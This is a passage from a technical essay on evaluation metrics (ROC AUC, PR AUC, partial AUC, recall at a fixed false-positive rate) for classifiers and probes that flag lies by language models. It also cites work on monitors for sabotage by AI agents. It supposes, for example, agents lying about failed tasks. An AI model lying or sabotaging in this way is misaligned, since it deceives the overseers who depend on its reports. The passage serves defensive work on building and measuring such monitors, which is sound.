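They also argue that rarity can affect ROC AUC. It has no effect if positives and negatives each keep the same distribution of scores, but sometimes "positive" means being above a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as severity. Raising the cutoff makes positives rarer and also more extreme, so they are easier to separate from negatives. In one of their simulations, a score with a correlation of 0.6 with the scale had a ROC AUC of 0.78 when half of the cases were positive and 0.91 when 0.5% were. For a score with a correlation of 0.8, the ROC AUC rose from 0.88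 to 0.98, so the gap between the two scores narrowed from 0.10 to 0.06. By the same logic, an honesty classifier could have a higher ROC AUC if the graders counted only flagrant lies as dishonest and treated milder ones as honest.

### Why straight lines between PR points are wrong

A test often gives only a few points on a curve, and the gaps between them must be filled to compute the area under it. On a ROC plot, it is correct to connect the points with straight lines. An operator can reach any point on the line between two thresholds by flipping a weighted coin to decide which threshold to use for each output. As the weight changes, the expected numbers of true and false positives change in proportion to each other.

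Precision doesn't change in proportion to recall, because its denominator, the number of flags, changes too. Davis and Goadrich illustrate this with a dataset that contains 20 positives. One threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and a looser one gives 10 true and 30 false positives. Between the two thresholds, each extra true positive comes with five more false positives.

| True positives | False positives | Recall | Correct precision | Precision on a straight line |
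|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error can be large when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only known point between the two ends of the curve has a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%, which is about nine positives and no false alarms. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives a PR AUC of 0.50, but the correct value is 0.031. After the ninth positive, each additional one comes with about 132 false alarms, so precision falls to about 7% at the tenth.

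This matters for classifiers that give many outputs the same score. A transcript judge that grades from 0 to 10, like the one Cooney and colleagues used, has at most eleven distinct scores, so interpolation can account for much of its curve. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten programs for computing PR AUC and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. Most of the programs agreed on ROC AUC, but they joined PR points differently and could give different PR AUCs. Programs that drew straight lines across tied scores could make classifiers look too good. The paper advises researchers to avoid those programs and to state which program, version and method they used. Average precision, as defined earlier, adds up rectangles, so it needs no sloping lines.

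### A floor that moves with prevalence

Even the worst possible classifier has a PR AUC above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculated how far above. The worst classifier ranks every honest output above every dishonest one. By the time its recall reaches r, it has flagged all of the honest outputs, a share 1 − π of the total, and dishonest outputs amounting to a share πr. Its precision is therefore

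πr / (1 − π + πr)

and no classifier can have a lower precision at that recall. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, for example, a recall of 60% with a precision of 20% would require 240 false positives, which is 40 more than there are negatives. The area under this lowest curve is

minimum PR AUC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.307 when half of the outputs are dishonest and 0.0005 when one in a thousand is. The minimum ROC AUC is 0 at any prevalence.

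Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum possible PR AUC and rescaling, so that the worst classifier scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes only a small part of the dependence on prevalence. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its PR AUC was 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original data, which had 24 negatives for each positive. After the correction, the scores were still 0.785 and 0.316. For rare events, the minimum is too small to matter, and the main problem is that precision itself depends on prevalence. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, consider precision-based metrics better suited to imbalanced problems, but acknowledge that these metrics, unlike ROC AUC, vary with the class ratio.

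*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows that a researcher can compare PR curves from different test sets by converting the precision at each recall level to a common prevalence. Brabec and colleagues recommend building the test set to measure recall and FPR accurately, then calculating a PR curve for each prevalence of interest. This answers the objection that PR curves depend on an arbitrary test set, but a PR curve calculated this way contains no information beyond the ROC curve and an assumed prevalence. Its advantage is that it shows precision directly. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* suggests showing both plots where possible, partly because PR curves alone may seem to neglect the negative class.

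### Precision gain and its price

Flach and Kull have a different objection to the area under the PR curve, which is that it takes ordinary averages of precision. Suppose precision is 50% at one threshold and 5% at another. Finding one lie takes 2 flags at the first threshold and 20 at the second. The average is 11 flags per lie, which corresponds to a precision of about 9%, while the ordinary average of the two precisions is 27.5%. Flach and Kull argue that precision should be averaged on the harmonic scale, which means averaging the reciprocals (here 2 and 20). The F1 score, a popular single-number summary, combines precision and recall this way.

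Their correction replaces precision with precision gain:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Precision gain is 0 when precision equals the prevalence and 1 when every flag is correct. Recall gain has the same form, with recall in place of precision. A classifier that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any prevalence, so the baseline doesn't change with prevalence. Points on the new curve can validly be joined with straight lines, and the area under it is directly related to an average F1 score on the harmonic scale. In 24% of the 886 tasks, the model with the largest area under the new curve was not the model with the highest ordinary PR AUC.

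The gain curve omits points where recall is below the prevalence. On one dataset in the study, AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, had a lower PR AUC than logistic regression (0.724 against 0.773) but a higher area under the gain curve (0.714 against 0.687). Mistakes at the top of AdaBoost's ranking had lowered its PR AUC, but the gain curve left them out. When one output in a thousand is a lie, the omitted part covers only recalls below 0.1%, so the omission matters little for rare events.

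The rescaling itself is a bigger problem for them. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| FPR | Recall | Precision | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 0.85% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 18% | 0.996 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 45% | 0.999 |

A threshold at which 95% of flags are false alarms has a precision gain of 0.98, which looks close to perfect. Putting the earlier formula for precision into the definition shows why:

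precision gain = 1 − FPR / TPR

Prevalence cancels out of precision gain, so at the 1% threshold this detector also has a precision gain of 0.98 on a balanced test set, where 98% of its flags are right. The correction makes the vertical axis comparable across datasets, but the axis no longer shows how prevalence affects the share of flags that are right, which is what made precision useful to an investigator.

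Anyone who knows the prevalence π can recover precision, which equals π / (1 − (1 − π) × precision gain), but the result is very sensitive to rounding. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a precision gain of 0.98 means a precision of 4.8%, and a gain of 0.999 means 50%.

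## The case for the ROC curve

Defenders of the ROC curve reply that rare positives don't inflate it. Each of its axes is a rate within one class, so the curve doesn't depend on how rare lies are. The hypothetical detector's precision was far lower at one lie in a thousand than on a balanced test set, but the detector was the same. PR AUC depends on both the classifier's quality and the prevalence of lies, so a low value can mean a weak classifier or just a test set with few lies.

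Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when events are rare. They argue that PR AUC is lower on imbalanced data because it measures something else, not because ROC AUC overestimates performance. They consider ROC AUC essential to report, but only as a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. They add that no ROC AUC value shows that a model is useful, even on balanced data.

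Pollanen accepts that AUC stays the same as the outcome becomes rarer, but sees this as a weakness because the share of flags that are correct does change. The dispute is therefore about what AUC should be used for.

### What changes with the imbalance

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers on datasets of 10,000 cases. They drew the negatives' scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positives' scores had the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the classifier. The datasets had 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, and the researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median ROC AUC stayed constant across the three ratios, while its PR AUC changed drastically.

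The table shows the exact ROC AUCs that these distributions imply, and the precision at the threshold that catches half of the positives.

| Classifier | ROC AUC | Precision, 1 negative per positive | Precision, 9 per positive | Precision, 99 per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.64 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Middle | 0.76 | 76% | 26% | 3.1% |
| Best | 0.86 | 88% | 45% | 7.0% |

The best classifier has lower precision on a test set with 99 negatives per positive than the worst has on one with nine. Someone comparing precision across published studies with different test sets could therefore easily prefer the worse classifier.

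Richardson and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of imbalance from PR AUC by subtracting the chance level, by dividing by it, or by rescaling the area to run from chance to perfect performance. None of these corrections worked, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. Each point on a full PR curve can still be converted to another prevalence, but the area alone can't.

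Their real-world example is predicting which parts of an antibody touch its target. About 27% of the test cases were positive. They compared Paragraph, a published model, with a simple baseline that uses only how often each position makes contact in the training data. Paragraph's ROC AUC was 0.89 and the baseline's was 0.87, a gap of 0.02. The gap in PR AUC was 0.09 (0.74 against 0.65).

The gap in ROC AUC is small because Paragraph's advantage lies mostly among the highest scores. When Richardson and colleagues measured the area only up to an FPR of 10%, Paragraph led by 0.07. Class imbalance does not explain the small gap, since the ROC AUC stayed the same when they resampled the negatives at random until the classes were equal in size.

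They then added more negatives by repeating the lowest-scoring one. This time ROC AUC rose towards 1 and PR AUC didn't change. Similarly, adding ten honest outputs to the bottom of the earlier ten-output list raises its ROC AUC from 0.69 to 0.86 and leaves its average precision at 0.42.

Richardson and colleagues argue that ROC AUC should rise here, because the extra negatives make the problem easier. They say the same of Cook and Ramadas's simulations, in which rarer positives were also more extreme. They are right, but this means a researcher can raise ROC AUC by padding a test set with honest outputs that nobody would mistake for lies. A researcher might do this by accident when testing an honesty classifier against replies to everyday instructions. PR AUC is much harder to raise in this way.

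Richardson and colleagues call the PR curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset, but they object to comparing PR AUCs between datasets with different class ratios.

### When ROC AUC stays constant

Whether recall and FPR stay constant depends on why the share of positives changed. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, distinguish two kinds of problem. In one kind, the class causes the features that the classifier uses, as when an infection causes a fever and a cough. An epidemic increases the number of infected patients but does not change their symptoms, so recall and FPR should stay the same.

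In the other kind, the features cause the class. Fawcett and Flach's example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he or she has no other commitments. If the golfer starts to play more often, the weather or those commitments must have changed, and recall and FPR will probably change too. Fawcett and Flach concede that the rates can also shift when a class contains several subgroups that grow unevenly. In mobile-phone fraud, for example, the legitimate users include businesses and teenagers, who use their phones differently.

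Lying by a language model may well resemble the golf example in part. If an agent lies more often because more of its tasks fail, its honest outputs will also include more reports of failed tasks, which may be harder for a classifier to distinguish from lies.

The resulting shift in ROC AUC can be modest. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulates patients whose features determine their risk, and varies only the baseline risk while keeping the strength of that relationship fixed. The best possible ROC AUC is 0.80 when 10% of patients have the event, and between 0.77 and 0.83 when 3% or 30% do.

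*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit models, shows why the ROC AUC depends less on the default rate as defaults become rare. In a logistic model, a borrower with score θ defaults with probability σ(α + βθ), where α sets the overall level of risk and β sets how strongly the score affects it. When α is very low, this probability is close to e^α × e^(βθ). The factor e^α is the same for every borrower, so it cancels out of the distribution of scores among defaulters. Non-defaulters become almost the whole population, so their score distribution is close to the population's. Neither distribution then depends on the default rate, and the ROC AUC approaches a constant. In an example with 200,000 loans, raising α from −1.22 to 0.51 changed the attainable ROC AUC by only 0.0034.

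*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compares metrics for six models over a range of prevalences. ROC AUC stayed mostly flat, with minor fluctuations at extremely low prevalence, while precision fluctuated much more. Small samples of positives may explain some of the fluctuation in ROC AUC.

### Both areas as averages of the false-positive rate

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further than defending ROC AUC. They reject the common claim that PR AUC is the better measure for comparing models when positives are rare. Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of the FPR. Place the threshold at the score of each dishonest output in turn, and record the FPR and the share of all outputs flagged. Then

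ROC AUC = 1 − mean of FPR

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (FPR / share flagged)

where both means are taken over the dishonest outputs. The ROC formula holds because the FPR at a lie's score is the share of honest outputs that outrank it. For the PR formula, (1 − π) × FPR is the share of all outputs that are false alarms. Dividing it by the share flagged gives the fraction of flags that are wrong, which is 1 − precision. Each lie raises recall by the same amount, so the mean precision over the lies is the area.

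In the ten-output list, the lies rank second and sixth, so the FPRs are 0.125 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.3125, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.6875. The shares of outputs flagged at those ranks, counting the lie itself, are 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing each FPR by the matching share gives 0.625 and 0.833, with a mean of 0.729. Multiplying that mean by 0.8, the share of outputs that are honest, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.42, the average precision calculated earlier.

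Apart from the constant 1 − π, the formulas differ only in the division by the share flagged. This division gives false alarms more weight at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few outputs. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which part of the ranking matters to the user, not on class imbalance.

That goes slightly too far, because the share of outputs flagged depends on prevalence. On a balanced test set, the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95 flags 4.1% of outputs at a strict threshold (an FPR of 0.01%) and 48% at a loose one (an FPR of 10%), so PR AUC gives the FPR about 12 times as much weight at the strict threshold as at the loose one. When one output in a thousand is a lie, the detector flags 0.018% and 10% at the same FPRs, and the ratio of the weights is about 550. PR AUC emphasizes the top of the ranking at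 any prevalence, but much more when lies are rare.

### What one repaired error adds

The second theorem of McDermott and colleagues is about the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. They define a mistake as an honest output ranked immediately above a dishonest one, and a repair as swapping the two. According to the theorem, every repair adds the same amount to ROC AUC, but repairs higher in the ranking add more to PR AUC.

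The ten-output list has two such mistakes, one at ranks 1 and 2 and the other at ranks 5 and 6.

| Ranking | Ranks of the two lies | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Top mistake repaired | 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lower mistake repaired | 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Either repair corrects the order of one of the 16 pairs of a lie and an honest output, so either raises ROC AUC by 1/16. The top repair raises precision at the higher-ranked lie from 1/2 to 1, while the lower repair raises precision at the other lie only from 1/3 to 2/5.

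The claim about PR AUC doesn't always hold when average precision is the estimate. If a repair moves the kth lie from rank r to rank r − 1, the precision at that lie rises from k/r to k/(r − 1), a gain of k / (r(r − 1)). The gain shrinks as r grows but increases with k, the number of lies found so far, so repairing a lower mistake can raise average precision more. For example, if a list has four honest outputs, then two lies, an honest output and a lie, repairing the top mistake gives an average precision of 0.319, and repairing the lower one gives 0.321.

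The published proof omits this exception because it treats the flagged share as constant, although a repair also reduces that share by one output. The exception occurs only when precision rises steeply further down the list, which is unusual for a good classifier. The theorem is therefore reliable as a general tendency but not as an exact rule.

### Groups with different rates of lying

The third theorem applies this tendency to a population with two groups. Suppose positives are much rarer in one group, and the classifier's scores for that group are perfectly calibrated, meaning each score equals the share of positives among outputs with that score. As the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable repair for PR AUC lies entirely within the other group approaches 1.

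The proof uses a limit on how many high scores a calibrated classifier can give. If a group has prevalence π, at most a fraction π/τ of its outputs can score above τ. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no more than 0.2% of outputs can score above 0.5. The group with few positives therefore has almost no outputs near the top of the combined ranking, where repairs add most to PR AUC. The theorem gives no figure for how rare the positives must be for this to matter. It also assumes perfect calibration, which McDermott and colleagues name as one of its largest limitations.

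They tested the effect on simulated data with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, starting from a ROC AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment they repaired mistakes one at a time for 50 steps. In another they repeatedly shuffled nearby scores at random and kept the version with the best overall PR AUC or ROC AUC. Selecting by PR AUC favoured the group with more positives, and in the shuffling experiment it lowered the other group's ROC AUC, while selecting by ROC AUC improved both groups.

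These simulations are weak evidence about how large the effect would be in practice. The groups had 200 cases each in the repair experiment and 100 each in the shuffling experiment, so the group with 1% prevalence had only one or two positives. The repair experiment's result also follows partly from its design. The researchers imitated selection by PR AUC by always repairing the highest-scoring mistake, and selection by ROC AUC by repairing a mistake chosen at random.

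McDermott and colleagues then used four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care. They compared groups by sex and by race in each dataset, which gave eight comparisons. For each comparison, they trained many models and checked whether overall PR AUC or overall ROC AUC correlated more strongly with an advantage for the group with more positives.

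The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences. Where the prevalences differed more, PR AUC was more closely associated with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of this effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). But the largest ratio was only about 2.8 and the lowest prevalence in any group was 9.3%, so the results don't show what happens when positives are truly rare.

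An honesty classifier may well face larger differences. Suppose half of a model's outputs are reports on failed tasks, of which 5% are lies, and half are answers to general-knowledge questions, of which 0.1% are lies. A developer who chooses between versions of the classifier by their overall PR AUC will tend to choose the one that ranks the reports best. That version suits a team that wants to find as many lies as possible per hour of reading. It is a poor choice if lies about general knowledge do more harm, and the overall PR AUC would not show this.

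Overall ROC AUC also has a problem with such a mixture. A score that only identifies the topic, giving every report on a failed task a 1 and every general-knowledge answer a 0, can't tell lies from honest outputs within either topic, so its ROC AUC is 0.5 on each. But its overall ROC AUC is about 0.75, because the reports contain 98% of the lies and only 49% of the honest outputs. Measuring each topic separately reveals both problems, if each contains enough lies to measure.

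### How the claim for PR AUC spread

McDermott and colleagues also looked for the source of the claim that PR AUC is better under class imbalance. They searched more than 1.5 million papers by keyword, used language models to narrow the results, and checked the remaining papers by hand. With a separate manual search, they found 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

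Davis and Goadrich are usually cited, in 144 papers, for the claim that the area under the PR curve is the better measure. They argued that PR curves can be more informative on skewed data, but they didn't make that claim about the area. McDermott and colleagues stress the difference because a curve shows a user many possible operating points, while an area reduces them to one number for comparing models.

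The review explains why the claim is popular but doesn't refute it, since a poorly cited claim can still be true. The practice has also continued. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that ROC AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a model for reading medical scans. Its developers chose the final classifier by the highest PR AUC on validation data because many abnormalities are rare. McDermott and colleagues would first ask whether missing an abnormality is worse than raising a false alarm.

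### When false alarms are expensive

McDermott and colleagues recommend PR AUC when false positives are far worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They prefer ROC AUC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used, when misses are worse than false positives, as in early cancer screening, and when scarce help must be shared fairly between groups.

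Flagging rare lies resembles choosing molecules if a person has to read every flagged output. Suppose a million outputs contain 1,000 lies and a team has time to read 1,000 outputs. Repairing a ranking mistake at rank 50,000 adds exactly as much to ROC AUC as repairing one near the top, but the team will never read that far. PR AUC is therefore the better of the two areas for this team.

The comparison with molecules is weaker if a flag only triggers a quick automated check and a missed lie could do serious damage. The operator might then flag 10% of all outputs, so mistakes far down the ranking would matter. ROC AUC is still a compromise in this case, because it gives every repair the same value, while McDermott and colleagues argue that a metric should favour repairs at low scores when misses do serious harm.

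PR AUC doesn't exactly match the reading team's needs either. The team reads the top 1,000 outputs, so moving a lie up one rank helps them catch it only if it moves from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000. Moving a lie from rank 2 to rank 1 can raise PR AUC considerably, but the team would have read it anyway. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects PR AUC as well as ROC AUC, because PR AUC doesn't keep the proportion of false flags below a set limit.

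Richardson and colleagues suggest that people who care only about the highest scores instead measure the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. They give the example of a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest an FPR limit of 10%. If nearly all of the antibodies are negatives, that limit allows about 10,000 false positives, a hundred times the number the researcher can test.

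## The case for judging only low false-positive rates

An FPR limit of 10% was too loose for Richardson and colleagues' own example, but the reason for setting a limit is that a detector's performance shouldn't count at thresholds no operator would use. At a threshold that flags 20% of honest outputs, for example, a detector checking a million outputs a day, nearly all of them honest, would produce about 200,000 false alarms a day.

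Most of the area under a ROC curve comes from thresholds like these. For the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95, 83% of the area lies at FPRs above 20% and only 0.4% at FPRs below 1%. In *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, a paper on medical tests, Dodd and Pepe (2003) object that the full area covers regions "in which one would never operate". In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) makes the same objection for monitors of AI agents. People who hold this view still use the ROC curve but measure only its left end, by either the area under that part or the curve's height at one point there.

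### Partial AUC

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit e:

A = ∫₀ᵉ ROC(t) dt

where ROC(t) is the recall at an FPR of t. Dividing A by e gives the mean recall over that range. In the ten-output list, a limit of 0.25 takes in the two highest-scoring honest outputs. Their strips have a width of 1/8 and heights of 0 and 1/2, so A is 0.0625 and the mean recall is 25%.

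The raw area is hard to interpret because its scale depends on e. A perfect classifier has an area of e, and random scores give a triangle with an area of e²/2. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed a rescaling:

rescaled partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (A − e²/2) / (e − e²/2))

The rescaled area is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect classifier, whatever the limit. *Complex Networks and the Drugs Repositioning Problem* (Bivort Haiek, 2017) gives an example with a full ROC AUC of 0.73 and an area of 0.0137 up to an FPR of 10%. Random scores would give 0.005 and a perfect classifier 0.1, so the rescaled area is ½ × (1 + 0.0087/0.095), or 0.546. That looks close to chance, although the mean recall over the range is 13.7%, nearly three times the 5% expected from random scores.

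Dodd and Pepe show that A is the probability that a randomly chosen negative is among the highest-scoring share e of negatives and that a randomly chosen positive outscores it. A researcher can therefore estimate A by counting the positive-negative pairs that meet both conditions. In the ten-output list, only one of the 16 pairs does, which again gives 0.0625.

Earlier methods fitted normal curves instead. Dodd and Pepe tested both approaches on simulated data in which 30% of the diseased patients scored far above the healthy ones and the other 70% scored just like them. One curve-fitting method's estimate of the area up to an FPR of 20% was 40% too low, while pair counting had very little bias. Pair counting was moderately less precise when the scores were normally distributed, but Dodd and Pepe still recommend it. An honesty classifier that detects one kind of lie and misses all others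 would produce similar scores.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A simpler measure is the recall at the threshold that flags a fixed share of honest outputs, such as 1%. McNeil and Hanley (1984) called it the "TP ratio at a fixed FP ratio" and showed how to calculate its confidence limits. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds this way, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an FPR of 1% to compare probes with other monitors for sabotage by AI agents.

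Recall at a fixed FPR describes a threshold that an operator could use, whereas partial AUC also averages over stricter ones. The measure also matches the standard statistical problem of finding the test with the highest recall for a given FPR. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the solution is to flag cases whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the case is positive divided by its probability if the case is negative.

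### Three detectors with the same ROC AUC

Three hypothetical detectors show how much the full area can leave out. For each one, the scores of honest outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of dishonest outputs are also normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ is 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the detector. The detector with σ = 1 is the one used in the earlier examples.

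The difference between a random dishonest score and a random honest one now has a variance of 1 + σ² instead of 2, so the earlier formula for ROC AUC becomes

ROC AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

An AUC of 0.95 requires μ = 1.645 × √(1 + σ²). Recall at threshold t is Φ((μ − t) / σ), and the threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33. When σ = 2, μ is 3.68, so recall is Φ((3.68 − 2.33) / 2), or 75%. The same steps give the rest of the table.

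| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean dishonest score (μ) | 1.84 | 2.33 | 3.68 |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |
| Rescaled partial AUC, FPR 0 to 1% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

At an FPR of 10%, the detectors catch almost the same number of lies, but at 0.1% the one with σ = 2 catches about 100 times as many as the one with σ = 0.5.

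The difference comes from the upper tail of the dishonest scores. With σ = 2, that tail is long, and a quarter of the lies score above 5.03, a level that only about one honest output in four million reaches. With σ = 0.5, the lies bunch together at moderately high scores. The top quarter starts at only 2.18, and 1.5% of honest outputs score higher than that. This detector scores nearly every lie above a typical honest output, but hardly any above the highest-scoring honest outputs.

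A wide spread also puts some lies among the low-scoring honest outputs. To catch 95% of lies, the detector with σ = 2 must flag 35% of honest outputs, compared with 15% for the one with σ = 0.5. An operator who must not miss a lie should therefore choose the detector with σ = 0.5.

A detector with a much lower ROC AUC can also have higher recall at strict thresholds. In Dodd and Pepe's simulation, 70% of the positives are indistinguishable from negatives, so the distributions imply a ROC AUC of only 0.65. But recall at an FPR of 0.1% is about 29%, compared with 22% for the detector with σ = 1 and an AUC of 0.95.

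### The precedent of membership inference

Privacy researchers had a similar argument over how to evaluate membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. They usually graded these attacks by balanced accuracy or ROC AUC. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting recall at a very low FPR instead, as researchers in many areas of computer security already did.

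Their argument starts from two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but attack A completely exposes some people and attack B is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues put attack A's ROC AUC at about 0.51, and counting pairs gives a value even closer to 0.50.

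A real attack had the same problem as attack B. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss (its error) on that record is low, since training reduces the loss on the records it uses. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its guess that a picture was not in the training data was right every time. The attack was therefore good at recognizing non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to expose members.

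Models have a low loss on some pictures whether or not they trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence that a picture was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack, LiRA, that corrects for this. The attacker trains many similar models, half with the picture and half without, and fits a normal distribution to each group's confidence on it. The score is the likelihood ratio between the two distributions at the target model's confidence on that picture.

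The table compares LiRA with the loss attack and an attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Carlini and colleagues compared eight earlier attacks. The one by Long and colleagues had the lowest balanced accuracy but the highest recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

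Later work adopted the new measure. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) follows Carlini and colleagues in reporting recall at FPRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. On news articles, its attack had a recall of 8.29% at a 1% FPR and 0.29% at a 0.01% FPR. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes recall at a low FPR as the usual measure, but notes that the standard way of estimating it often requires training an impractical number of models.

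The precedent applies only partly to honesty classifiers. Both fields have reason to avoid false positives, but low recall is a bigger problem for a monitor than for an attacker. An attacker who identifies 2% of the people in a medical dataset has already done serious harm, while a monitor that catches 2% of lies misses the other 98%. The monitor's operator may therefore reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for higher recall.

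### Choosing the limit

Critics object that the FPR limit is a choice and that it can determine which classifier ranks first. The ROC curves of the three detectors cross at FPRs between 9% and 17%, so the detector with σ = 0.5 has the highest recall at an FPR of 20% and the lowest at 1%. The limit also affects the size of an improvement. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's recall was about four times that of the best earlier attack, and at 0.001% it was about twenty times.

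Rescaling the partial AUC doesn't remove this dependence. Ma, Bandos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On use of partial area under the ROC curve* that the rescaled value rises as the range widens for the kinds of ROC curve common in practice. For the detector with σ = 1, it is 0.69 up to an FPR of 1%, 0.84 up to 10% and 0.95 over the whole curve. Values from studies with different limits are therefore not comparable, even though a classifier at chance always scores 0.5.

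Dodd and Pepe accept that the range is a choice and say it should depend on the harm from false positives and the benefit from true positives. They note that other researchers have recommended false-positive limits as low as 5% for cancer screening. In diagnosis, where missing a disease may be the worse error, they would restrict the area to a range of high recall instead.

A team can also base its FPR limit on how many false alarms it can read. If it can read 1,000 per million outputs, the limit is about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the prevalence, as long as lies are rare enough that nearly all outputs are honest. A limit of 1% would allow ten times as many false alarms as the team could read.

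A developer can also train a detector for the chosen range of false-positive rates, though the evidence that this works is limited. When Gao trained a probe for partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%, its recall at that limit rose from 78% to 81%, although its ROC AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A version trained for a 5% limit lost recall.

### Noise and prevalence

Discarding most of the curve also discards data. In a test with 1,000 honest outputs, only ten fall in the range up to a 1% FPR. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the chosen range.

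But a narrower range doesn't always mean more uncertainty. In numerical studies, Ma and colleagues found that widening the range could either raise or lower the uncertainty of the rescaled partial AUC, and concluded that the partial area could often have a statistical advantage. This can happen partly because the full area includes noise from parts of the curve where the detectors may not differ.

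Averaging over a range and measuring at one point can also lead to different conclusions. McClish compared ROC curves for head scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the difference was statistically significant at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. A researcher who tried both measures and reported only the significant one would mislead readers, so choosing the measure and the limit before the test is safer.

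Neither measure depends on prevalence. The detector with σ = 2 catches 75% of lies at an FPR of 1%, but if one output in a thousand is a lie, its precision at that FPR is only 7%. At an FPR of 0.1%, its precision is 38%. Precision can be calculated from the prevalence and the TPR at a given FPR, but not from the prevalence and a partial or full AUC.

### Comparison with PR AUC

PR AUC also emphasizes the top of the ranking, but the formula of McDermott and colleagues implies that how strongly it does so depends on the share of lies in the test set. The table shows the effect on the three detectors.

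| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR AUC, half of outputs dishonest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| PR AUC, one output in a thousand dishonest | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
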